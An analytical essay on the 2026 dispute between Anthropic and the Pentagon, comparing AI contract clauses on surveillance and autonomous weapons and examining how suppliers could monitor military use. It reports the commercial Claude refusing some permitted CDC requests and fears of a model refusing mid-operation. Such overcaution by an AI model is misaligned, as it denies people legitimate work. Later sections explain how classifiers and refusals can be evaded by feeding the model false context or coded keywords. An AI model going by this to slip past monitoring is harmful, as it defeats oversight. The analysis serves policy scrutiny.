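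The request for a rehearing was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are limited evidence, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

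### Could a restricted model fail during an operation?

The Pentagon's strongest argument is about reliability in combat. Suppose officers plan a rescue around a model, and halfway through it refuses a request that resembles something its developer trained it to avoid. People could die even though nobody at the company meant harm. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas as writing of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

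A milder version of this had already happened outside the military in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but soldiers might not have time to wait for a fix.

The argument also covers future versions of Claude, which Anthropic trains. The D.C. majority noted that the Pentagon can't keep using models "trapped in amber". A company with strong moral views could build those views into the next version without saying so, and testers might miss them because nobody fully understands how these models produce their answers. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

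Anthropic replied that its two red lines for the Pentagon were only contract terms and couldn't disable a model. Once Claude is on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't change the model, shut it down or see what officers type. The model stays the same until the Pentagon installs a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test first.

The government offered no evidence against this and changed its argument instead. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he omitted this claim and discussed only the risk from updates.

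This reply addresses the fear that Anthropic could switch Claude off. It addresses the concern about training less fully, because testers can try only a sample of the situations a model will encounter. But every supplier trains its models, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other black box. Removing two clauses from the contract also wouldn't have changed what Claude had learned.

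A contract limit can still cause more ordinary problems. A senior official told Axios that the restrictions left a large grey area and that the Pentagon couldn't negotiate individual uses with a company. An officer who has to ask a lawyer whether something counts as mass surveillance will lose time.

This gives the Pentagon good reason to test models hard, ask for a military version that refuses less, and keep a second supplier ready. It would justify blacklisting one company only if that company were more likely than its rivals to tamper with its own product. The Pentagon's main evidence against Anthropic was that the company had asked questions and disagreed in public, but a company planning secret sabotage would have had good reason to avoid both.

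### What each side paid

Anthropic could easily afford to lose the contract itself. The 2025 award was worth at most $200 million over two years. In February 2026 the company raised $30 billion from investors at a valuation of $380 billion. About 80 percent of its revenue came from business customers.

The penalty (P in the bargaining model) was potentially much larger than the contract (V). Anthropic told Lin that if all the government's measures took effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It estimated that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be ten times the award's maximum value.

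But these are the company's own forecasts, and they assume sanctions that Lin blocked within a month. Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that the designation had already cost it billions in lost business. The losses Lin described are smaller. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Many defence contractors also began looking for ways to end their reliance on Claude.

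The government's lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had kept growing. Lin gave this little weight because her order had been protecting the company since March. For the same reason, the growth doesn't show that a company could hold out without court protection. Anthropic's shares began trading later in the year, so the designation evidently didn't shut it out of the stock market.

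The effects on the Pentagon were mostly delay and disruption. Its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, a period that ran out at the start of September. Michael said on 10 September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, Vincent reported. Maven and other Palantir work had moved months earlier. The Pentagon missed its deadline, although Lin's order suspending some of the government's measures may have slowed the move.

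During the migration, the Pentagon depended on a company it had called a threat to national security. Hegseth required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months, and the military reportedly relied on it heavily in the war with Iran. Anthropic argued in court that this was contradictory. The continued use weakens the claim that officials feared sabotage, though a customer that can't switch immediately may have to keep using a system it distrusts.

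Michael told reporters that the change had "been great", and that military users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster. His account is not a fair test of the models, because he had written the memorandum that the Pentagon used to justify the designation and so had a strong reason to praise the move away from Claude. Another official told Vincent that with Claude at home he could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. He attributed the difference to features missing from GenAI.mil, such as the ability to build agents, so his comparison is not a fair test of the models either.

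### Replacing Claude

When Anthropic refused, none of the "many other vendors" Hegseth referred to could immediately take over its work. Scientific American reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to loosen their safeguards on the Pentagon's unclassified systems, but in February their tools were not yet running on its classified networks.

OpenAI agreed terms for classified work that same week. In a memo to his staff, which The Information published, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor. On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with eight companies, and by September people were using ChatGPT and Grok in Maven.

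Because of these agreements, Anthropic's refusal delayed the Pentagon by some months, when it might otherwise have been a lasting obstacle. The agreements also reduced the bargaining power of every supplier after Anthropic. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, and that his first priority was now to have several.

Anthropic had the most leverage while its replacements were still getting ready, but it kept supplying Claude and offered to help the Pentagon switch to them. Threatening to withdraw the model during the war might have won a concession, but it could have endangered soldiers and would have confirmed the Pentagon's fears. This is a serious problem for the inside-influence strategy, because a supplier the military depends on can't threaten to withdraw its product without destroying the trust that was supposed to give it influence.

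Anthropic kept its commitment but lost its influence over the uses it cared about. It could keep the commitment because the contract was small, most of its customers were elsewhere and a judge blocked the harshest penalties. But none of these gave the Pentagon a reason to accept the limits. While Anthropic's terms applied, they restricted what the military could do with its main classified model, at least on paper. Since the migration, the military has had to follow only the law, its own policies and whatever terms the other suppliers obtained.

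The break was not complete. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would offer a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. Around the same time, news outlets reported that NASA and the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying the model. Officials were evidently willing to deal with Anthropic when it had something they badly wanted. Lin's account of the talks does not suggest that the company regained any say over surveillance or autonomous weapons.

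## How a red line is written into a contract

Anthropic lost its Pentagon work over limits on using its AI for mass domestic surveillance and for autonomous weapons without proper human control. OpenAI and Google say their AI should not be used for these purposes either, yet the Pentagon signed with both. This is partly because lawyers can write the same red line into clauses of very different strength.

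Outsiders know more about some of these contracts than others. OpenAI published several clauses of its 27 February agreement and, after widespread criticism, two more sentences on 2 March, but it has not released the whole contract. Google's terms were leaked to the news site The Information, which The Decoder quotes in *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. A Pentagon official confirmed only the "lawful use" wording in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

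Anthropic's terms are the hardest to determine. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger thezvi describes them using public and private sources, but does not quote the 2025 contract and warns that the private sources could be mistaken or lying. The blogger also says the 2025 contract covered classified networks, which conflicts with The Intercept's description of classified deployment as the subject of the follow-up deal that Anthropic refused.

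| Terms | How outsiders know them | Domestic surveillance | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Commentator with private sources | Bans mass surveillance; wording unknown | Bans use without a human in the decision to kill; wording unknown |
| Pentagon's draft for Anthropic, early 2026 | Same commentator, partly quoting the Pentagon's negotiator | Allows analysis of bulk data on Americans | Human oversight and a way to disable the system "as appropriate" |
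| OpenAI, 27 February | Published text | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | Model won't "independently direct" weapons where law or policy "requires human control" |
| OpenAI, added 2 March | Published text | Not to be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" | No published change |
| Google, April | Leak, partly confirmed | "Not intended for" mass surveillance | "Not intended for" weapons "without appropriate human oversight" |

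### A search for everyone who visited a mosque

Suppose a Pentagon agency has bought location records that a data broker gathered from ordinary phone apps. An analyst asks an AI model to list every phone that was inside a mosque in Tulsa last month, so the agency can identify their owners.

The agency's lawyers would probably approve the search. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* reports that the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) bought Americans' location data without a warrant, and that the Pentagon told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that the DIA's lawyers had approved the practice. A declassified 2022 intelligence report also describes purchases of commercial data by the Pentagon and other parts of the government.

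A contract clause that only repeats the law would therefore not stop the analyst. It gives the supplier grounds to object if the customer breaks the law, but it has the same gaps as the law. If Congress or the president loosens the rules, the clause loosens too, and the supplier has no say.

**Anthropic's 2025 terms.** Anthropic would very likely have objected to the search. In the last days of its talks with the Pentagon, according to thezvi, it offered to allow work under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the main law on spying inside the United States, but would not agree to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans. The contract might not have supported the objection, though. "Domestic mass surveillance" is not a standard term in American law, and any definition in the contract is not public. A government lawyer could argue that a search of one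 mosque isn't "mass" surveillance.

The draft Anthropic rejected would have allowed the search. According to the same account, the Pentagon compromised on other wording at the end but insisted on being able to analyse this kind of data.

OpenAI's terms of 27 February let the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". Intelligence work had to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and with two statutes, an executive order, and Pentagon directives that require "a defined foreign intelligence purpose". An agency could meet that last requirement by saying it was looking for a foreign suspect's contacts.

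The clause also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities". A search limited to one building and one month is not unconstrained. The agency could add that information anyone can buy isn't private. "These authorities" refers to the same laws, which already leave room for the search.

OpenAI's additions of 2 March are much closer to a real prohibition. They drop the word "mass" and bar domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". According to the additions, the Pentagon understands this to cover deliberate "tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through the purchase or use of commercial data. In ordinary English, that wording describes the analyst's search fairly well.

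### How a government lawyer might read it

Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, tested the new language by imagining himself as an "evil DOW General Counsel" who wanted to get around it. He went through the important words one at a time in an analysis that thezvi reproduces.

He begins with the word "surveillance". Because the clause mentions FISA, he would argue that the word has the meaning intelligence lawyers take from that law, roughly the use of a device to intercept the contents of someone's communications. On that reading, an agency that searches records it has bought is only analysing data it lawfully owns, not intercepting anything.

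He would have more trouble with "tracking", but he would argue that it means following a particular person over time. A single search for everyone who went to a mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York has no particular target. "Monitoring" also suggests something ongoing, so a search an analyst runs once would not count.

Finally, he points to the phrase "the Department understands this limitation to prohibit", where the drafters could have written "this limitation prohibits". A lawyer could claim that they chose the longer version because it was weaker, recording what officials thought in March 2026 rather than setting a rule. But the Pentagon would find it awkward to later disown a written statement of what it understood, and thezvi thinks the statement helps to establish what both sides intended.

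Carson's argument about "surveillance" is the weakest part of his reading. The added sentence expressly includes "the procurement or use" of commercial data. If analysing purchased data could never be surveillance, tracking or monitoring, those words would have no effect, and courts usually try to avoid reading a contract that way. In addition, FISA defines the term "electronic surveillance", while OpenAI's clause uses "surveillance" alone.

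His point about single searches is harder to answer. If the analyst followed the same phones home every week, that would be tracking on almost any reading. So the clause might stop the agency from following the worshippers but not from making the list.

Carson said only that the Pentagon might read the contract this way. He thought that if officials acted in good faith, the restriction on commercial data would go beyond current law and be a welcome improvement. The Intercept notes that he co-founded Public First, a political group that gets some of its funding from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. His motives matter less here than they would if he were relying on private information, because readers can check his argument against the published wording.

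A government lawyer could read two other phrases in the March text narrowly. One is "consistent with applicable laws," which could mean that the ban on domestic surveillance is compatible with the law, or that it prohibits only what the law already prohibits. On the second reading, the sentence would add almost nothing to the original agreement.

The word "intentionally" is a separate problem because intelligence agencies that collect information about foreigners often pick up information about Americans too. They call this incidental collection, although they know it will happen. A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI told The Intercept that "intentionally" was a "get out of jail free card". In the mosque case, the agency could say that it was looking for a foreign suspect and that the Americans on the list were incidental. Location records don't show citizenship, which would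 help it make that claim.

The word has an ordinary purpose, however. Without it, the Pentagon might break the contract whenever a legitimate search for a foreign spy turned up an American's name. A tighter clause could keep the exception for accidents but require analysts to delete what they find about Americans, or forbid them to search bulk data by place of worship, though no published clause does either.

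### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI says the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to use the company's models for it. It says the additions make explicit that its tools won't be used for domestic surveillance, including surveillance that uses purchased data. By that account, Carson's imaginary lawyer would be acting against what both sides had agreed.

The company also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. This would be important in the mosque case because it would presumably rule out use by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which has bought location data before. But this assurance does not appear in the contract language that OpenAI published, and Carson told The Intercept that he did not believe it was in the contract. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national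 security lawyer at the Justice Department, said that a real restriction would be written into the contract, and that only releasing the contract could settle the question.

OpenAI weakened its case by misstating the law. A user of the social network X asked Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's national security chief, whether the Pentagon could analyse commercially available data at scale. She replied that it had "no legal authority to do this". The Pentagon's lawyers had taken the opposite view years earlier. If OpenAI's negotiators shared her belief, they may have relied on the law to forbid something it allows.

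OpenAI's better reply is that it doesn't depend on the contract alone, because it can build its safety stack to refuse such a search. But according to thezvi, negotiators worried that once a supplier had agreed to all lawful uses, it could not legally design its model to refuse one. A specific ban would give the supplier a basis for refusing. So the March additions may help even if a clever lawyer could get around them in court, because OpenAI's engineers can apply the company's own reading of "surveillance" until someone makes them stop.

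In September an OpenAI spokesperson told The Intercept that the company's signed agreement reflects all its published red lines. In some of the released documents, the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise how often its model refused military requests. OpenAI and the Pentagon said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision.

### Google's "not intended for"

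Google's terms would do the least to stop the search. The leaked text, as The Decoder quotes it, says the system is "not intended for", and "should not be used for", domestic mass surveillance. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, says this wording has no legal weight. It expresses Google's disapproval of such a use, but the Pentagon would not breach the contract by going ahead.

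Even as a statement of purpose, the sentence is ambiguous. The phrase "without appropriate human oversight" comes after both surveillance and weapons. Google may have meant it to apply only to weapons, but a government lawyer could apply it to surveillance too, which would make a mass search acceptable as long as an appropriate person supervised it.

Another sentence denies Google any right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions about operations. Google could still object to an unlawful decision, but the agency would have a legal opinion approving the mosque search. Google would have to show that the opinion was wrong, possibly without knowing that the search had taken place. Google also agreed to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks, so it would have difficulty insisting that they block the search.

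Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that Google was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. A Google spokesperson called the deal a responsible approach and said the company remained committed to a consensus that AI should not be used for these purposes. That is Google's own position, and the leaked terms give the company no evident way to hold the Pentagon to it.

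Based on what is public, OpenAI obtained a promise about what the Pentagon will do, while Google only recorded its hopes. The full agreement may contain stronger clauses that nobody has leaked.

### "Appropriate" human control of weapons

The clauses on weapons depend heavily on Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. It dates from 2012, and the version in force at the time of the OpenAI deal was the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which has no clear definition. It does not ban any particular weapon system, as a Pentagon official told reporters, including Breaking Defense (2023), when the revised text came out.

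This creates a problem for OpenAI's clause, which bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". No American statute bans lethal autonomous weapons. The directive requires appropriate human judgement, but officials could decide that a commander had exercised enough of it by choosing when and where to launch a weapon that then selected its own targets. Arguably, no rule would then require human control, and the clause would not apply. Similarly, OpenAI's clause on other high-stakes decisions covers only those that already need a human's approval under the same rules.

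OpenAI's answer is again mostly technical. It says fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, and its contract covers only models in the cloud. If that is right, the cloud restriction limits the Pentagon more than the clause on weapons does. thezvi reports that Anthropic thought the restriction made no difference, because its model would have run in the cloud anyway.

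The Pentagon's draft for Anthropic had a similar loophole. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, described a clause in which the department would ensure "appropriate human oversight" and keep the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers saw the words "as appropriate" as a way out of the whole obligation. Officials could go without an off switch if they decided that one was inappropriate. They might have a sensible reason, such as a fear that an enemy could use it to disable the weapon, but the Pentagon would still decide when the promise applied.

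Google's phrase "appropriate human oversight" has the same weakness. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told The Information that the phrase does not necessarily require a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire.

A red line about autonomous weapons may also fail to cover much of what language models do in war. A model can help choose targets while a human gives every order to fire, which is reportedly how the Pentagon used Claude in Iran. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that links sensors, decisions and strikes as a weapon system in its own right. Until it does, a supplier that worries about targeting needs a separate clause to cover it.

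### Does OpenAI's contract freeze today's law?

Critics quickly asked what would happen if the government changed the rules that OpenAI's contract cites. OpenAI answered that the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so the Pentagon would have to follow current standards even if the rules later became looser. If this were true, OpenAI would have solved one of the main problems with an all-lawful-uses clause.

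The published text gives this claim only limited support. Lawyers can freeze a standard by citing a dated version of it or by excluding later amendments. OpenAI's contract gives a date for one document, the 25 January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. It cites that version in a sentence requiring "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before anyone uses AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. The sentence on human control refers to law, regulation and policy without a date, so that requirement could easily change when the policy does.

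The surveillance clause mentions the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, but those years are part of the laws' names. Congress has amended both laws many times, and lawyers normally use those names to mean the current versions. thezvi writes that almost all the legal opinions he saw rejected OpenAI's interpretation, although he could see a case for it on the directive.

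The answer also depends on who can change each rule. Only Congress can amend the statutes, and the courts interpret the Fourth Amendment. But a president can rewrite Executive Order 12333, which governs intelligence agencies, and the defence secretary can rewrite the directives.

On 5 June, the White House memorandum on AI and national security ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year. One aim, according to the office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth in a letter that a quick revision could compress testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

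The deadline fell in early September. If a revision weakened the rules on both testing and human judgement, OpenAI could reasonably argue that the 2023 testing standard still applied to its models. It would find it much harder to argue the same about human control, the part closest to its red line.

### What a supplier can do about a breach

A clear clause can still be weak if the supplier can do little when the customer ignores it. In *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Duffy writes that OpenAI can enforce its agreement only through its right to terminate it, and points out that Anthropic also thought it was free to walk away.

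Terminating the contract would be a drastic response to one search of one mosque. OpenAI would have to give up all its classified business, and perhaps risk a penalty like Anthropic's, over something its own lawyers might not be sure was a breach. The Pentagon can therefore expect OpenAI to let small violations pass. A right to suspend one group of users, or to demand an audit, would give OpenAI a more believable threat because it would lose less by carrying it out.

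OpenAI may not be able to leave the contract immediately. As Business Law Today explains, standard federal contracts contain a disputes clause that requires the supplier to "proceed diligently" with the work until the dispute is resolved. Ordinary commercial contracts seldom have such a rule. A federal supplier that stops early can itself be in breach, and it may damage the performance record that officials consult before awarding new contracts.

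OpenAI's prototype agreement may not include this clause, but a company that negotiated the right to exit quickly could lose it when it moves to a standard production contract. A supplier that cares about its red lines should check the disputes clause as carefully as the surveillance clause.

### What Congress might change

For people who want stricter limits, one advantage of tying contracts to the law is that a ban by Congress would apply to every supplier, including those that negotiated badly. Google gave up any right to veto lawful decisions, but the Pentagon could not use that clause to defend a search that a new statute had banned. It also could not switch to a more willing supplier, as it did when Anthropic refused.

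Congress has made more progress on weapons than on surveillance. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill with a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes its main requirements:

- Human operators must be able to supervise a system and to intervene or shut it down.
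- The system must keep records of how it selected targets.
- The Pentagon must test it in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt.
- The Pentagon must keep a database of failures and near misses.
- Nobody may use AI to make the decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

The committee's Republican majority accepted most of this from a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. It also adopted parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, who wanted to guarantee "ultimate human responsibility" for lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The draft still largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI.

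If this bill became law, OpenAI's clause on weapons would be much stronger, because a statute would then require some forms of human control. The bill still uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it adds specific duties that officials would find harder to interpret away. It also assigns much of the checking to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

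Outside groups want more precise rules. Axios reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a "five-second rule" to ensure a person has time to think before approving a strike. Five seconds is very little time to check a target, but a number is easier to enforce than the word "appropriate".

The Senate draft would do less about the mosque search. Liang notes that it is less specific about domestic surveillance than bills from other Democratic senators, including Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin. Unless Congress restricts what agencies can do with purchased data, the search will probably stay lawful.

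The House committee's version of the defence bill calls for the Pentagon to update its own directive and leaves it more discretion. The full House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing it with the Senate committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, and on 22 October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to put robust limits in the final text.

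### Senator Warren's questions

Congress has also had trouble finding out what the contracts contain. On 6 July Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the classified-network agreements the Pentagon had announced on 1 May with SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. She complained that, despite earlier requests from Congress, the Pentagon had disclosed only that the companies allowed "lawful operational use". She asked for the full texts by 20 July.

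Several of her questions are directly relevant to the mosque search. She asked whether the Pentagon buys bulk data such as location records, whether it uses or plans to use AI to analyse that data, and whether the eight agreements allow "incidental, non-targeted surveillance". A yes to the last question would suggest that the government reads words like "intentionally" much as Carson feared.

She also asked whether OpenAI's terms on 1 May matched those of 28 February. The public has been judging OpenAI by clauses from February and March, and a later agreement could have strengthened or replaced them.

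She also asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of them narrower language that it did not offer Anthropic. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the terms OpenAI got. If the Pentagon agreed, Google signed a weaker surveillance clause than it could have had. If the Pentagon refused, the strength of a supplier's red lines depended partly on how badly the Pentagon needed a deal when that supplier was negotiating.

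## Whether the supplier can see and stop a forbidden use

Suppose OpenAI's contract does forbid the search for everyone who visited a mosque. The analyst can still run it unless the software blocks it or somebody at OpenAI finds out. One person close to the Pentagon's talks with AI companies told Axios that "the whole game" was making sure a system was safe to deploy and being able to check afterwards how people had used it. To enforce a limit, a supplier needs four things:

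- **Sight:** it has to learn enough about a use to recognise a breach.
- **Authority:** it has to have the right to judge that the use is forbidden.
- **A means of refusing:** it has to be able to block a request or a user.
- **A credible exit:** it has to be able to end the service, and the customer has to believe that it might.

### What Anthropic could see

In the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes step in. The safeguards are much weaker in Claude Gov, the version for national security users, according to an order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The court calls the usage policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit".

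In February, one person familiar with the negotiations told Axios that Anthropic could see how the Pentagon used Claude and was confident that the Pentagon followed its policies. Another doubted that Anthropic could see enough to know. By April, Axios reported, Anthropic was telling the appeals court in Washington that it had no visibility and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed a model. Anthropic had a reason to stress this, because the government said it could sabotage military systems. But the government had just as strong a reason to contradict Anthropic's claim and produced no evidence against it, so its April account is more believable.

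Anthropic therefore could not directly check whether the Pentagon was respecting the company's two red lines. It could still ask Palantir or read the press, but the Pentagon had treated Anthropic's question about the Venezuela raid as a sign of hostility.

Any control that lets a supplier stop a forbidden search could also let it stop a lawful operation, so a customer that fears interference will try to remove the control. According to *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026), Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, swore that the company could update Claude only if the government and its cloud provider approved. The Pentagon nevertheless said it was working with cloud companies to make sure Anthropic's leaders couldn't change anything on their own.

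### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. At the time, the military was reportedly running Claude inside Maven, Palantir's targeting platform. Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in the strike, and he said he didn't know, according to The Intercept. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that he also said a human makes the final decision.

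Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

Palantir's statement could be true even if those reports are right, because software can work as designed and still pass on an old record. Palantir also has an obvious interest in making that statement, and outsiders can't check it without the Pentagon's findings.

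If an officer approved the strike, it probably didn't cross Anthropic's red line on autonomous weapons, so even perfect enforcement of that line might not have prevented it. But Amodei had defended the line by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough to trust with lethal decisions. A strike like this could be important evidence about Claude's reliability, and Anthropic doesn't know whether Claude was involved.

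### OpenAI's safety stack

Fortune's *OpenAI in talks with Pentagon after Anthropic blowup* (2026) reports that Altman told OpenAI's staff the government was willing to let the company build its own safety stack of technical, policy and human controls.

If an analyst typed in the mosque request, this kind of stack could catch it at several points. A classifier could flag the request before the main model answered. The main model might refuse because of its training. Another classifier could check the answer, and an OpenAI employee with a security clearance could look at the record later.

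Whether a supplier can see and stop a forbidden use depends on where the model runs. In a cloud deployment, the model runs in a data centre and people send it requests over a network. In an edge deployment, a copy runs on the device itself, such as a drone, and can keep working without a connection. A supplier is unlikely to be able to monitor a copy inside a drone. OpenAI argues that its red lines are easier to enforce than Anthropic's were because it provides its models only through the cloud, runs its safety stack as it thinks best, and keeps security-cleared staff "in the loop".

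But Claude also ran in a cloud operated by Amazon, and Anthropic couldn't read the prompts or alter the model. A supplier gains control only if it operates the safeguards and can read the records. If OpenAI can check for itself whether its red lines are being respected, as it says it can, it has much more control than Anthropic had.

OpenAI made these claims before it had settled the details. In early March its national security policy lead, Connie LaRossa, said the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. The two sides had set aside three months to work out questions including the technical safety mechanisms.

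Classifiers are also limited in what they can recognise. In the memo where he called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", Amodei argued that a model lacks the information to determine whether a human is supervising a weapon, or whether the data it is analysing comes from Americans or foreigners. A user can often get past a refusal by giving the model false information about the data. Amodei guessed that in military uses such controls were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater".

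Those percentages are a competitor's guess, but his reasoning holds up for the mosque search. A classifier might detect the word "mosque" or coordinates in Tulsa. If the analyst replaced them with code numbers, the text would contain only a list of phones and a square on a grid. Classifiers should be better at blocking help with a chemical weapon, because the dangerous information is in the text, while the facts that determine whether a search is domestic surveillance may never appear there.

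Even a good classifier would give its human reviewers a lot of work. As an invented example, suppose military staff send a million requests a day and 100 of them are forbidden. A classifier that catches 90 percent of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would flag about 10,000 permitted requests and 90 forbidden ones. Reviewers would have to read more than 100 flagged requests for every breach they found, and on a classified network only people with security clearances could do this.

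### The engineers with clearances

OpenAI wanted researchers with security clearances to track how the military uses its technology, a source told Axios (*Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, 2026). It also wanted to keep strengthening its monitoring as it learned from real use.

The contract amendment of 27 February, which The Intercept obtained, requires OpenAI's engineers to help government employees install and use the system. The engineers can work in "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in each region. They could also watch for breaches, but they may come to identify with the unit they work beside, as regulators posted inside banks may do with the bank.

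The amendment's blacked-out section on "System Oversight" may give OpenAI real inspection powers. The papers released on Google and xAI contain no such section, but outsiders can conclude little from this because in September The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' agreements on classified networks.

Secrecy also makes it harder for the supplier to act on what a cleared employee finds. She can't describe a classified operation to colleagues who lack the right clearance, who may include the people who decide whether to confront the Pentagon.

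### Targeting from the cloud

OpenAI's cloud restriction makes the most sense for a weapon that has to act alone. A drone that finds and attacks its own target can't rely on a distant data centre if the enemy is jamming its signal. Some drones already carry their own software. According to The Intercept, The New York Times reported in August on fully autonomous drones that use machine learning on Nvidia chips.

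But a model in a data centre can help choose a target hours before anyone launches a weapon. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude for "target identification" in Iran. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that much of modern warfare consists of people in command centres making complicated decisions behind monitors (Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX*). Those people can easily use a cloud model.

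OpenAI can fairly answer that its red line covers directing autonomous weapons, not helping a human choose targets. In that case the cloud restriction works as OpenAI says, and critics disagree with what the red line covers. OpenAI seems to take the distinction seriously. Axios reported in February that the company was bidding in a Pentagon drone contest only to turn spoken commands into digital instructions, not to control drones or select targets.

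The restriction still doesn't guarantee that a human makes the decision. While the connection lasts, software can send a request to a cloud model and pass the coordinates it returns to a weapon. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reported that Google's deal gives the Pentagon access through an API, an interface that lets other programs use the model directly. A supplier that sees only the request and the answer can't tell whether an officer reviewed the coordinates before they reached the weapon.

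And an officer who does review them may approve them too readily. Scientific American interviewed Kahn, who studies automation bias, people's tendency to delegate too much to machines. No classifier can measure how carefully the officer read a list before approving it.

### Who decides that a use is forbidden

A supplier that sees a suspicious request also needs the right to do something about it. Altman told staff that the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI on how to apply the technology but did not want its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea. "You do not get to make operational decisions," he said, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*.

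On 4 March Anthropic proposed a clause conceding that its licence gave it no right "to control or veto lawful Department of War operational decision‑making". Google's leaked terms use nearly the same words. So the companies disagree less about who makes military decisions than about who controls the model's safeguards.

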